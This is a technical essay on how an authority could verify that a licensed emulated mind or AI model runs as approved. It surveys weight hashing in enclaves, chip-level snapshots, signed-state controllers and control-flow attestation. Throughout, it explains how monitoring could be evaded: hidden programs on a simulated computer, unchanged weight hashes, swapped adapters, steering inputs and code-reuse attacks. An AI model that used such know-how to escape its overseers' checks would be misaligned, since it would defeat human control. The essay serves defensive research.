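Resource limits make questions about a program's behaviour decidable in principle. A computer with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ possible states. A program that receives no new input and returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so an observer could decide whether it stops by watching at most 2ᵇ steps. This is impractical for most real programs, because even 64 bytes of memory have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible states. Limits on time and memory are more useful for restricting the size and speed of a hidden program.

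### A mind that runs another mind

Suppose the server is running exactly the emulator and mind file that the authority approved. The emulated mind can follow instructions, so it is a kind of interpreter. If someone sent it a description of a second mind, it could in principle work through that mind's computations step by step, and the hashes of the emulator and the mind file would still be correct.

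Doing this by thought alone would be extremely slow. If the second mind needs 10¹⁵ simple operations for each second of its experience, and the first mind can do one per second, each second of the second mind's experience would take about 32 million years. Even if the emulator ran the first mind a thousand times faster, it would take about 32,000 years.

The risk is much greater if the emulated mind can use a computer, such as a simulated one in a simulated office. The emulator runs that computer, so any program on it is just data to the emulator, and the server's kernel detects only the approved emulator. A second mind could run on the simulated computer far faster than anyone could work through the same computation in their head. The closest current example is an AI model that can write and run Python code, because the hashes of its weights and of the program that runs them stay the same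 whatever code it writes.

The authority could approve only emulators without a simulated computer, but then the mind couldn't do most kinds of office work. It could instead require the simulated computer to run only programs on an approved list. The emulator would hash each program before running it, and the authority could trust those hashes because it had approved the emulator. The list would have to exclude general-purpose interpreters unless they checked their scripts in the same way. The emulator can't check the mind's own thoughts like this, so the scheme wouldn't cover instructions that the mind follows in its head.

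A resource limit could restrict programs that the list misses. Suppose the approved mind needs 90 per cent of the server's processing capacity to run at normal speed, and the emulator gives the simulated computer at most 10 per cent. A second mind of the same kind could then run at no more than a ninth of normal speed, although one that needed less computation could run faster. The limit has to apply to the simulated computer, because if it applied only to the server as a whole, the company could pause the approved mind and use nearly all the capacity for the second one.

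## Checking the file that holds a mind or a model

Neither the launch digest nor the emulator's hash identifies a mind file that the emulator reads as ordinary data, so the authority needs evidence about the file. AI developers have a similar problem with a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) because the weights are often too large for the launch image.

### Hashing the weights at startup

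Three systems from 2026 check the weights inside a protected virtual machine that uses an NVIDIA H100 GPU. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, which lets an AI service send a user's data out of the enclave only after recording what it will send, to whom and why. CORDE's container image includes a manifest of the expected hashes of the model's files. The service downloads the files separately, and a measured loader checks them against the manifest at startup before the model may load.

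*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that lets several parties question a model about one another's private data without seeing the data. The system hashes the model's weights at startup and signs the hash together with a nonce. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses a similar method in a sandbox where regulators can monitor AI agents before release. One model plans the agent's actions, another carries them out, and a third judges whether they comply with privacy law. The verifier checks the hash of each model's weights.

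| System | What it hashes | When | What a verifier can conclude from a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORDE | Weights, configuration and tokenizer (which turns text into numbers) | Before the model loads | The approved loader is running, and it accepts only the approved files |
| Trusted Model Environment | Weights, including any adapter (a small set of extra parameters) | Once at startup | Later signed results refer to the model with this hash |
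| KNOX | Weights of each model | Once per run | This output came from the model with this hash, on this input, in an enclave paired with an attested GPU |

CORDE refuses to load the wrong weights, while the other two report which weights they loaded and leave the decision to the verifier. As with other code loaded later, refusal is safer for the licence, but approving a new model means building a new container image and publishing a new reference value. The other two let the same approved program load any model, so the verifier must check the weights hash as well as the launch measurement.

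CORDE also checks more of the model's files, because the same weights with a different tokenizer would receive different numbers for the same text and could behave quite differently. A mind file might come with settings for the simulated body or senses, which the authority would need to approve too.

### Changes after startup

KNOX's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that each output came from the weights it hashed. KNOX hashes the input and output of every call, but it reuses the weights hash from the start of the run. Trusted Model Environment does the same to save time. If the weights in memory changed an hour after startup, both systems would keep signing the original hash, and the verifier's checks would all pass even though the output came from different weights.

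Because the enclave keeps the host machine out, such a change would have to come from a hardware fault or from software inside the enclave. Hardware faults can be accidental, or an attacker can cause them deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *LM-Fix* (2025) cites experiments on GPU memory in which causing one useful flip took about 30 hours per memory bank. The paper's system checks the model after each prompt, before releasing the answer, by comparing values from the model's last layer with references computed in advance. If they differ, it repairs the damaged parameters without reloading the whole model. The check can detect a fault soon after it happens, provided the fault affects the values it compares.

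Many changes are intentional. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that developers keep fine-tuning models (training them further on new data) or quantizing them (storing each weight in fewer bits). Each change requires a new measurement and a new signature. Adapters are easier to miss because they change the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. Trusted Model Environment includes its adapter in the hash. If a system hashed only the original weights, the company could add any adapter and the hash would still match.

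The weights may also change between the check and their use, because the main processor usually hashes the file before the machine copies it to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara propose having the GPU hash the copy it will use.

A hash of a language model's weights doesn't cover its working data. As the model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a cache, which a server may reuse for other requests that begin with the same text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of this cache when the server stores it, and again at every reuse. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the weights. The paper argues that the hash doesn't need to resist deliberate forgery, because a fault changes only a few bits. That is reasonable for faults, but an intruder who could choose what to write might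 construct a false block with the same hash.

### The cost of checking again

Suppose the mind file is 1 terabyte and the machine can hash 10 gigabytes a second. A complete check then takes 100 seconds. If the machine can do nothing else while hashing, checking every hour takes up 2.8 per cent of its time.

Existing software can be much slower. Duddu and He took 58 to 65 seconds to hash models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If each parameter took two bytes, their system hashed roughly 0.27 gigabytes a second and would need about an hour to hash a terabyte. One of their models answered a typical query in 1.9 seconds. Hashing its weights before every query would have made each answer take about 32 times as long.

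GPUs could speed up hashing. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a CPU can need several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model, and say that their GPU method takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The GPU figure seems optimistic, because they put GPU memory speed at 1 terabyte a second or more, and at 1 terabyte a second just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond. Their design also needs a future Intel feature before the hardware can attest the result.

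A cheaper method is to check a random sample. Suppose the machine divides the file into a million blocks of 1 megabyte and keeps a hash of each in a protected hash tree, as dm-verity does for disks. If a fraction f of the blocks has changed and the machine checks n blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one changed block is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the blocks have changed, a random sample of 300 will include a changed one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The machine hashes only 300 megabytes, which takes 0.03 seconds. If only one block in a million has changed, the same sample size finds it about 0.03 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding that block, the machine would have to check 950,000 different blocks, which takes 95 seconds, almost as long as a full check.

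Sampling therefore works well for detecting a substituted model or a fine-tuning run that adjusts all the weights, because nearly every block would differ, but it is likely to miss a single flipped bit.

If the change stays in memory, the machine can find it by gradually checking every block. At 300 blocks a second, it would cover the whole file in about 56 minutes and use 3 per cent of its hashing capacity. The order of the checks should be secret and random, as in SMARM+. Signed results could include the time of the last complete check, which would give the authority more information than a hash from startup.

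The most thorough option is to check weights every time the chip reads them. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SILK*, designed such a system for accelerators that keep weights in memory outside the chip. They assume that an attacker can alter anything in that memory at any time:

1. Before deployment, trusted software divides the weights into small units (256 bytes each for 4-bit weights). It hides a 36-bit check in each unit by changing some of the least significant bits, and uses a secret key to calculate what the check should be.
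2. As the weights arrive, the chip verifies each unit's check. In the fastest setting, it may start calculating with a unit once the next unit has also passed.
3. The chip holds back its results until it has verified a longer tag that covers a whole segment of 32 units.

In tests on a model with half a billion parameters, the hardware design added 0.41 per cent to the time for reading the weights, compared with 1.95 per cent for a more conventional method. Changing the weights made the 4-bit models less than 0.4 per cent worse at predicting text, on average.

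The hidden checks complicate licensing because they depend on a key that differs between devices, so the same mind file would have a different hash on each machine. The authority would have to embed the checks itself or trust whoever did. SILK also does not cover malicious models that someone has authorised, so a company that could authorise its own mind files could still run an unlicensed one.

### Snapshots from the chip's memory

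The startup checks and repeated hashing depend on software in the company's own virtual machine. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having the AI chips themselves record which weights they hold. The aim was to let governments verify that nobody was using large numbers of chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. The scheme has three parts:

- **On the chip:** firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, or a hash of it. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot covers only a part.
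- **At the data centre:** the developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. The developer must show that training according to the transcript would have produced the weights in the snapshot.
- **In the supply chain:** governments keep track of the chips, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

Inspectors then examine a random selection of chips. By the same sampling formula, if 1 per cent of a large stock of chips took part in a forbidden run and saved a snapshot during it, inspectors who examined 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did.

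This would be simpler for a model or mind file that isn't supposed to change. It wouldn't require a transcript, because each snapshot should exactly match part of the approved file. If the company had a different mind loaded when a snapshot was taken, the snapshot's hash would not match, even if the company restored the approved one before the inspection.

Shavit lists several limits. Companies already owned hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs, and governments might not be able to upgrade or even find them. The scheme doesn't cover small training runs or consumer hardware. Someone could also copy a finished model undetected and run it on consumer GPUs, where checks would miss it just as they would miss a server that the company never registers.

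Later work has kept the idea but not yet put it into practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years. It says the chip should ideally sign each snapshot, but that logging would probably be useful even on existing chips. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would issue signed certificates about the amount of computation, the type of work, or properties of the model and its data.

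A company could hide the certificates that incriminate it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would address this by requiring the company to account for all its computing. Suppose a verifier knows that the company ran 1,000 chips continuously for 30 days, which is 720,000 chip-hours. If the company's certificates cover only 650,000, it has to explain the other 70,000.

### Certifying a mind that learns

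A digital mind that forms memories would constantly change its own state. The authority could check the mind file's hash against a reference value when the emulator loaded the file, but a minute later the hash would differ for legitimate reasons. Rehashing and sampling would only show that the mind had changed.

The authority can instead certify how the mind changes. If S₀ is the starting state, xₜ the input at step t, and U the update rule that the emulator applies, each new state is:

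Sₜ₊₁ = U(Sₜ, xₜ)

The authority needs evidence that S₀ has the approved hash, that U is the approved rule, and that U produced every later state from the one before it. A measurement of the emulator covers U if U is part of the emulator's code. At each step, the emulator could sign a record containing the step number and the hashes of the old state, the input and the new state. The verifier would check that no step number was missing and that each record's old-state hash matched the new-state hash in the previous record.

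A toy mind whose state is a single number shows what this chain can prove. At each step, the mind averages its state with the input. It starts at 10, receives 20 and moves to 15, then receives 5 and returns to 10. If the company had replaced the 15 with 40 between the two steps, the second record would begin with the hash of 40 although the first had ended with the hash of 15, and the verifier would detect the mismatch.

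But the company can also get from 10 to 40 without breaking the rule, by giving the mind the input 70. Real minds and models are harder to steer, though fine-tuning a model on chosen data can change its behaviour considerably while following an approved training procedure. An unbroken chain therefore proves that the mind developed from the approved one under the approved rule, but not that the authority would approve of the result. The licence would also have to restrict the inputs or require someone to examine the mind from time to time.

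Each record can be computed quickly if the step changes only a small part of the state. Suppose 1,000 of the million blocks in a 1-terabyte mind change during a step. The emulator can hash those blocks, update the branches of the hash tree above them, and reuse every other hash. Hashing that 1 gigabyte takes about a tenth of a second at the earlier speed. But if a fault altered one of the other blocks, the reused hash would not reflect the change, so the machine would still need to check the whole state periodically. If every step changed most of the mind, each record would take the full 100 seconds.

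*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) runs an operation such as pretraining, fine-tuning or quantization in an enclave, measures the operation with its inputs and outputs, and puts the measurements in a quote. A quote for fine-tuning could show that a particular procedure turned one model into another using a particular dataset. If the output hash in one quote matched the input hash in the next, a verifier could follow the model through several rounds of training.

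Training data can be too large for protected memory, and the operator could alter data left on disk at any time. If the data fits in protected memory, PAL*M hashes it once while loading it. Otherwise, it hashes each record when the training program reads it. It combines these hashes with a function that gives the same result in any order, because training programs usually read records in random order. PAL*M added less than 11 per cent to the running time of common operations. However, it attests separate training jobs, and a mind that learned continuously would need an unbroken series of attestations for as long as it ran.

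Rerunning part of the process, as in Shavit's scheme, would be a more direct check, but it raises a moral problem if the mind is conscious. On Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs contain twice as much experience, rerunning an hour of the mind's life would make it live through that hour again, including any pain.

### A controller that accepts only signed states

A signed record lets the authority discover afterwards that someone has replaced a mind's state. In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a program that would refuse to continue from a replaced state. The program is meant to protect a digital person from anyone who obtains their code and wants to run it in horrible conditions. The person would live in a virtual home they control, and nobody outside could read or alter their mind.

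The program, which Christiano calls a controller, contains a secret key. At each step, someone gives it an encrypted state and a new input. The controller then does the following:

1. It checks that the state carries a signature made with its own key.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It runs the person and their home for one step with the new input, which gives a new state and an output.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state.
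5. It returns the new state and the output.

The operator stores the state between steps but can't read it. If the operator changes even one bit, the signature check fails and the controller stops. The first state needs a signature too, so whoever sets up the controller decides which mind it can run.

Christiano would use indistinguishability obfuscation to keep the key secret from an operator who has the controller's code. This cryptographic method rewrites a program so that it still works but its code doesn't reveal secrets such as the key. It doesn't require a trusted chip, but Christiano puts the slowdown nearer to a factor of 10 billion than to 10. At 10 billion, one second of the person's life would take about 317 years to compute.

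Christiano suggests obfuscating only the controller and doing most of the work with faster methods. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, might eventually slow the work by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The controller could also have an untrusted computer do the work and then verify the result, which might slow it by a factor closer to 2 than to 100. Christiano would not be surprised if the whole system eventually ran at half normal speed, but also finds it quite plausible that it would be 10 or 10,000 times slower. These figures are guesses about future cryptography.

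An enclave could do the same job with far less overhead by keeping the key in protected memory, but the person would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer. The authority could also use an enclave, because the enclave's quote could show which controller was running. The authority could sign the starting state so that the controller would run only that mind.

Christiano lists several ways even the obfuscated version could fail. The cryptography might be breakable. An attacker could try trillions of malicious inputs to find a fault in the home's software. The person might be persuaded to reveal their own code.

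The signatures also don't prevent copying or rewinding, because an old state still has a valid signature. An attacker could save a state, try a billion conversations from that point, and keep the one in which the person agreed to something. Each conversation would be a valid history. Christiano notes that no program on an ordinary computer can prevent this by itself.

The remedy is a small piece of trusted hardware with its own key and a counter. The hardware signs each input together with the current count, then adds one to the counter. The controller accepts an input only if it has the right count for the current step. Suppose the counter is at 500. The hardware signs one input with 500 and after that signs only with 501 or higher. If the attacker restores the state from step 500, the controller will again require an input signed with 500, and the attacker has only the original one.

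A trusted outsider, such as the licensing authority, could do the signing instead, with a message back and forth for every new input. The authority would then know that only one copy of the mind was running, but the mind would have to wait for a reply before it could hear or see anything new.

Christiano also describes a version with simpler hardware, in which each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one but never both. For each step, the controller turns the new input into a string of 100 bits and requests one secret from each of 100 devices. Each bit determines which secret a device reveals. A different input gives a different string, so at least one device would have to reveal its other secret. Each step uses up 100 devices. Christiano also suggests replacing the trusted hardware with quantum computers, which he gives at least an 85 per cent chance of working but says needs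 more analysis.

A commenter on the post proposed building the restriction into a chip. The manufacturer would load a mind into the chip's memory and then blow a fuse so that nothing outside the chip could write to that memory. The mind could still learn, because the chip's own update rules could change its state. If the chip attested the mind's hash when the fuse was blown, the authority would have evidence about the starting state, and the hardware would enforce the update rule. The authority would not need a signed record of every step, although the company could still influence the mind through its inputs.

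The fuse blocks writing but not reading, so someone could copy the mind and run it on a machine without these protections. The commenter suggested that the chip could require the mind's consent before anyone read its memory, but did not see how the mind could tell whether the copy was going to another secure chip. Christiano's counter scheme may solve this, because the manufacturer signs the public key of every secure device it makes, and the mind checks that signature before it allows a copy to start on the device.

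## Recording the path a program takes

The licence also depends on the emulator's code executing as written, which matching hashes for the emulator and the mind file can't establish.

### How unchanged code can run in the wrong order

When one function calls another, the machine saves a return address, usually in writable memory. Programs written in C and C++ often contain memory errors, such as copying an input into a space that is too small for it. The excess can overwrite a nearby return address, which lets whoever supplied the input choose what code runs when the function returns.

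Most computers refuse to execute instructions from writable memory, so an attacker can't simply run new code sent with the input. Code-reuse attacks get round this by using instructions already in the program. In return-oriented programming, the attacker makes the processor run a series of short fragments that each end in a return. Jump-oriented programming uses fragments that end in an indirect jump or call, meaning one whose destination the program reads from memory as it runs. Other attacks run whole functions in an unintended order. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) explains that an attacker can chain such fragments into arbitrary malicious actions without adding or changing any instructions.

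An enclave doesn't rule out these attacks, because the licensed company still supplies the emulator's inputs. If an input triggers a memory error, the emulator overwrites its own memory.

### Recording every branch

According to Ammar and colleagues, the first design for control-flow attestation was C-FLAT. It works on a map of the program called a control-flow graph. The graph divides the program into blocks, which are stretches of code with no branches inside them, and shows every legal move from one block to another. C-FLAT then goes through these steps:

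1. Before deployment, the verifier calculates a digest for each legal path through the graph and stores it.
2. A tool replaces every branch, call and return in the program with a jump to a short recording routine. The original destinations of direct branches go into a read-only table.
3. The verifier sends a nonce and the name of the operation it wants to check, and the program starts.
4. At each branch, the recording routine works out where the program is coming from and where it is going. It passes both to a recorder in the secure world of ARM's TrustZone, which the program can't modify.
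5. The recorder adds the block to a running hash, and the program continues at its real destination.
6. When the operation ends, the recorder signs the result together with the nonce. The verifier looks for the result among its stored digests.

The running hash follows almost the same rule as a TPM register:

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Nᵢ)

Nᵢ identifies the block that the program is leaving, and the chain starts from zero. The final value therefore depends on which blocks the program left and in what order. Because the recording relies on added instructions, the machine also has to attest the program's code.

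### A program with one branch and one loop

Suppose a small part of the emulator decides whether to run a mind file. It has six blocks:

- **A (1):** check the file's signature. If it is valid, go to B, otherwise to C.
- **B (2):** load the file, then go to D.
- **C (3):** display an error message, then go to F.
- **D (4):** if the mind still has steps to run, go to E, otherwise to F.
- **E (5):** run one step, then return to D.
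- **F (6):** stop.

The toy rule from measured boot can stand in for the hash. It triples the old value, adds the block's number and keeps the last two digits. If the signature is invalid, the program takes the path A, C, F, and the value goes from 0 to 1 (0 + 1), then to 6 (3 + 3), then to 24 (18 + 6).

The loop complicates the recording for a valid file. If every pass through D and E went into the same chain, each number of steps would give a different final value. C-FLAT avoids this by treating the loop as a separate small program. After A and B, the value is 5 (3 + 2). The recorder saves this value and starts a new chain from zero for each pass, which gives 4 after D and 17 after E (12 + 5). It counts how often it gets 17. When the loop ends, it returns to 5 and continues with D and F, which gives 19 and then 63 (57 + 6).

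Suppose a memory error in block C lets someone redirect the program from C to B. The emulator displays its error message and then runs the unsigned file anyway. Every block on this path is genuine, but the graph has no move from C to B.

| Path | Final value | Loop record | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, F | 24 | None | Yes |
| A, B, then three steps, D, F | 63 | 17, three times | Yes |
| A, B, then 1,000 steps, D, F | 63 | 17, 1,000 times | Yes |
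| A, C, B, then three steps, D, F | 98 | 17, three times | No |

The verifier needs only two final values and one loop value to recognise every legal run, and none of these values is 98. It also learns how many steps the mind ran. If a step could take two routes, such as one when the mind is awake and one when it is asleep, the report would count each route separately but wouldn't show the order in which the mind woke and slept.

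If two parts of a program call the same function, the graph contains a legal return to each of them, so an attacker could make the function return to the wrong caller without leaving the graph. C-FLAT therefore numbers each call and its return, and treats only matching pairs as legal.

### The syringe pump

Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on the control program of an open-source syringe pump, a device that dispenses exact amounts of fluid. They ran it on a Raspberry Pi 2 without an operating system. The program has 13,000 instructions, and its graph has 332 moves, including 20 loops. The final digest was the same for every dose because the dose changed only how many times one loop ran. The longest result, including the loop records, was 1,527 bytes.

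They then attacked the program in three ways. The first attack chained fragments of the program's code to move the pump without a command, and the digest matched no legal path. The second changed the variable that holds the dose. The program still followed a legal path, but the loop count showed that the pump had dispensed the wrong amount. The third made the program register a key press that hadn't happened, which a loop count also revealed. The verifier could detect the last two attacks only because it knew what the pump was supposed to do. The authority would likewise need to know what the emulator had been told to do before it could judge a run that followed a legal path.

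The overhead grew in proportion to the number of branches. Recording added 1.2 seconds when the pump dispensed 0.5 millilitres and 4.8 seconds when it dispensed 2 millilitres. Abera and colleagues put this at 0.03 to 0.13 per cent of the total time, because a pump might take an hour to deliver such a dose. These percentages are a poor guide to the overhead in a program that keeps the processor busy. The pump spends nearly all its time waiting, while an emulator would calculate constantly and incur the full overhead of every branch. Between 72 and 80 per cent of the overhead came from the recorder's own work, and most of the rest came from switching in and out of the secure world.

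### Too many paths for a single digest

A list of legal digests is practical for the pump's simple program but usually not for larger ones, because the number of paths can grow exponentially, a problem known as path explosion. A program that makes 30 independent two-way decisions has 2³⁰ legal paths, or about 1.07 billion, and storing a 32-byte digest for each would take 34 gigabytes. Each further decision doubles the number of paths. A computer that calculates a million digests a second would need 18 minutes for 30 decisions, 13 days for 40 and 36 years for 50.

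A verifier with an incomplete list can't distinguish an attack from a rare but legal path. Even with a complete list, an unknown digest shows only that something went wrong, because nobody can recover the path from the digest. If the verifier knew every input, it could run the program itself and compare one digest, but for the emulator that would mean running the mind a second time.

The machine could instead send the path itself. A log with one bit for each decision would need only 30 bits in this example, compared with 256 for the digest, and the verifier could follow it through the graph one move at a time. But the log keeps growing while the program runs. *SpecCFA* (Caulfield, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) reports that a 518-byte version of the syringe-pump program produced a log of 54,600 bytes.

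Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues (2018), in *ScaRR*, chose a design between these two. They divide the path at checkpoints, such as system calls and the start or end of a thread, and hash each stretch separately. If the 30 decisions fell into six stretches of five, the verifier would need only 6 × 2⁵ = 192 digests. It makes three checks:

- Each digest is legal for its stretch.
- Each stretch starts at the checkpoint where the last one ended.
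- Every function returned to the place that called it. To check this, the verifier keeps a shadow stack, which is its own record of the calls that have not yet returned.

Toffalini and colleagues tested ScaRR on a standard set of demanding programs, using an Intel i7 computer. ScaRR recorded between 250,000 and just over 400,000 stretches a second, depending on the program. The verifier checked about 2 million a second on average, so it could keep up with roughly five to eight such programs at once. A million measurements produced around 80 megabytes of network traffic, which compression reduced by more than 95 per cent on average. Even with compression, a single program producing 300,000 measurements a second would send about 100 gigabytes a day. The researchers did not measure how much recording slowed the programs.

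ScaRR's instrumentation needs the program's source code, which the verifier of a commercial program may not have. *ReCFA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) works from the compiled program and doesn't calculate legal paths in advance. It records calls, returns and indirect jumps. To shorten the log, it leaves out calls that always follow from events already recorded, keeps only one copy of each distinct route through a loop, and then compresses what remains. This removed 93.2 per cent of the events in the paper's tests.

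The programs took 42.3 per cent longer on average, though some barely slowed down and one took more than four times as long. Keeping one copy of each route also discards how many times the program followed it, so ReCFA would not reveal the changed dose in the syringe-pump test.

SpecCFA shortens the log without losing information. The verifier sends the device a list of path segments that are likely to occur often, each with a short symbol, and the device logs the symbol in place of the segment. If the path A, B, D, G has the symbol 1, the log contains 1 wherever the program took that path. The verifier has the same list, so it can restore the full log. An attack is unlikely to follow a listed segment, so its path should appear in full.

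One well-chosen expected stretch cut the syringe pump's log by more than 92 per cent and an ultrasonic sensor's by more than 97 per cent. In the version that uses TrustZone, the average time to add a log entry rose from 4.4 microseconds to 7.6 with one expected stretch and 20.8 with eight. The device still finished sooner overall because it had less to sign and send. Compared with recording the full path, using two expected stretches cut the run time of three of the six programs by about 81 to 95 per cent.

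| Design | What the verifier receives | What the verifier needs in advance | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-FLAT | One digest, with a digest and count for each route through a loop | A digest for every legal path | Small control programs |
| ScaRR | A digest for each stretch between checkpoints | A digest for every legal stretch | Large programs on a PC processor |
| ReCFA | A shortened log of calls, returns and indirect jumps | The control-flow graph | Large programs on a server processor |
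| SpecCFA | A full log, with symbols for expected stretches | The control-flow graph and the list of symbols | Sensor and control programs on microcontrollers |

C-FLAT reports when an operation ends, which suits a pump that delivers one dose at a time. An emulator that runs for months would need partial reports along the way. ScaRR provides these, so its verifier can detect an attack while the program is still running.

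Designs also differ in how they detect branches. Like C-FLAT, ScaRR and ReCFA add instructions to the program, which makes it larger and slower. Custom circuits can detect each branch as the processor executes it, without slowing the program, but they require a new chip. Ammar and colleagues found that existing hardware designs were all for small embedded devices. Many Intel processors can already trace their own branches, but Toffalini and colleagues decided against using this feature, partly because earlier researchers had lost some of the trace.

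### Blocking a bad jump or reporting it

A machine can also check its own jumps, which is called control-flow integrity. Before an indirect jump, call or return, the program or the processor checks the destination against the control-flow graph. If the graph doesn't allow it, the program usually stops. Ammar and colleagues compare control-flow integrity with secure boot, and control-flow attestation with load-time attestation.

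Local checks can stop an attack before the bad jump happens, whereas a remote verifier detects it afterwards. They need no network connection and reveal nothing about the program's activity to outsiders. Zhang and colleagues report that local checks usually add 5 per cent or less to running time, compared with the 42.3 per cent they measured for ReCFA. Recent Intel and ARM processors include features that support such checks.

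Their rules usually allow some moves that the program should never make, because working out the exact graph of a complex program remains an unsolved problem. Most of these systems also judge each move separately, without considering how the program got there. In an attack called control-flow bending, every move is in the graph, but together they make the program do something malicious. A full log includes all these moves, so a verifier has a chance of recognising the malicious path. The log can also reveal ordinary programming mistakes that lead to an unintended path, and help investigators find the fault that let an attacker in.

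Ammar and colleagues add that researchers have tested control-flow attestation against attackers much less thoroughly than local checks. They describe a long series of successful attacks on local checks, including some on the strictest designs. The shorter record of attacks on attestation may only mean that fewer people have tried to break it.

For the licence, local checks alone produce no evidence, and the company might not tell the authority that one had failed. But the authority could refuse to approve any emulator built without such checks. The launch measurement would then show that the checks were present, though not that they had succeeded, with almost no extra overhead. The authority could reserve path recording for a few short operations, such as checking the mind file's signature. Ammar and colleagues also see promise in combining local checks with path recording. They cite CFA+,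 a 2024 design that enforces some jump destinations locally and records the path with little added code.

### Getting the report off a compromised machine

An attacker who controls a machine can stop it from sending its log. The verifier will treat the missing log as a failure, but will have no record of what happened or which fault to repair. Control-flow auditing is meant to ensure that the verifier receives the log anyway.

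Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues (2024), in *TRACES*, built such a system for an ordinary ARM microcontroller with TrustZone. A supervisor in the secure world takes control of the device when any of three things happens:

- A timer runs out, which in the prototype takes five seconds.
- The audited program ends.
- The memory for the log is full.

The supervisor signs the log and a hash of the program's code, then sends both to the verifier. It resends them until it receives an authenticated reply, and the program can't continue in the meantime. If the verifier approves the log, the program resumes. Otherwise, the supervisor carries out a repair the verifier has chosen, such as disabling or erasing the program.

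Caulfield and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately faulty sensor program. An overlong command overwrote a return address and trapped the program in a loop, so it stopped taking readings. The verifier used a shadow stack to find the false return address in the log, then ordered the repair.

TRACES guarantees that the program stops if the report doesn't arrive, but it can't ensure delivery when the connection is cut. This would be useful for the licence, because the company could no longer keep the emulator running while ignoring the authority. But it would also freeze the mind whenever the connection failed. An attacker also has some time to act before each report, up to five seconds in the prototype or until the log is full. Shorter intervals reduce this time but interrupt the program more often.

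Recording greatly slowed some programs. With the recording instructions, a search program took 13.4 milliseconds instead of 0.6, and the ultrasonic sensor's program took 0.4 instead of 0.2. Including the time to send and check the evidence, the tested programs took about 12.5 to 268 milliseconds longer from request to final report, mostly because of the time spent transmitting the log.

*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) reduces the program's waiting time by dividing the log's memory into two parts. When one part is full, the device sends it while the program resumes and fills the other. The program waits only if both parts are full and the verifier hasn't replied.

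Suppose a part takes four seconds to fill, and sending it and receiving approval takes six. A device that waits for each reply works 40 per cent of the time. With two parts, it can fill one while the other awaits approval, so it waits only two seconds after filling each one and works 67 per cent of the time. If sending and approval took less than four seconds, it would hardly need to wait.

The design gives the protected hardware its own communication link so that the program can't interfere with a report while the device is sending it. Lengert and colleagues built a prototype on a programmable chip. Unlike TRACES, their design won't run on existing microcontrollers. It also lets a compromised program run for longer than TRACES does, because the program resumes before the verifier has examined the latest part of the log.

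### From microcontrollers to servers and enclaves

Most of this work still concerns small devices. Ammar and colleagues compared 20 attestation designs, of which only four were for ordinary programs on larger computers and none covered those computers' kernels. Three of the four, including ScaRR and ReCFA, trust the operating system. That trust would be a serious weakness on a server whose operating system the company controls. On a protected virtual machine, the authority could at least check the kernel's launch measurement, but an intruder who later took over the kernel could falsify the record.

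The fourth design, GuaranTEE (2022), adds instructions to programs in Intel's SGX enclaves to record the path each program takes, so it doesn't need to trust the operating system. But if an attacker gains full control of the program inside an enclave, any recording code in the same enclave is at risk too.

*HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recorder outside the program's enclave. It runs two enclaves side by side on Keystone, the RISC-V enclave system. One contains the program, and the other checks its path. Keystone's security monitor, which neither enclave can alter, collects the evidence.

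The evidence comes from hardware performance counters, which processors already have to help developers find slow code. They count events such as completed instructions and branches taken. The system uses only counters that give the same result each time the same code follows the same path. The check works as follows:

1. Whenever the program leaves its enclave, for example to send an output, the monitor saves the counters and the program's current position.
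2. The monitor blocks the memory that the enclave shares with the rest of the machine.
3. The checking enclave searches the control-flow graph for a path between the last two positions that would produce those counts.
4. If there is one, the monitor unblocks the shared memory and the output can leave. If not, it stops the program.

An attacker may therefore control the program for a while, but can't send secrets out through shared memory unless the path passes the check. The system adds no recording instructions to the program and needs no new hardware.

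Suppose two legal routes connect two exits. One has 12 instructions and two taken branches, and the other has 15 instructions and three taken branches. If the counters show 14 instructions and two taken branches, the program must have left the graph. Now suppose the first route also contains a loop, and each pass adds four instructions and one taken branch. Then 16 and three, 20 and four, and many other pairs become legal. An illegal path that produces one of these pairs will pass the check.

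Pott and colleagues found that the method worked well for short, simple stretches of a program but had a low detection rate for long, complex ones, which is its main weakness. Adding more measurement points shortens the stretches but slows the program. They accept this weakness partly because the design never rejects a legal path. They criticise an earlier system with two enclaves for building its graph from sample runs, since a legal path that didn't occur in the samples would cause a false alarm.

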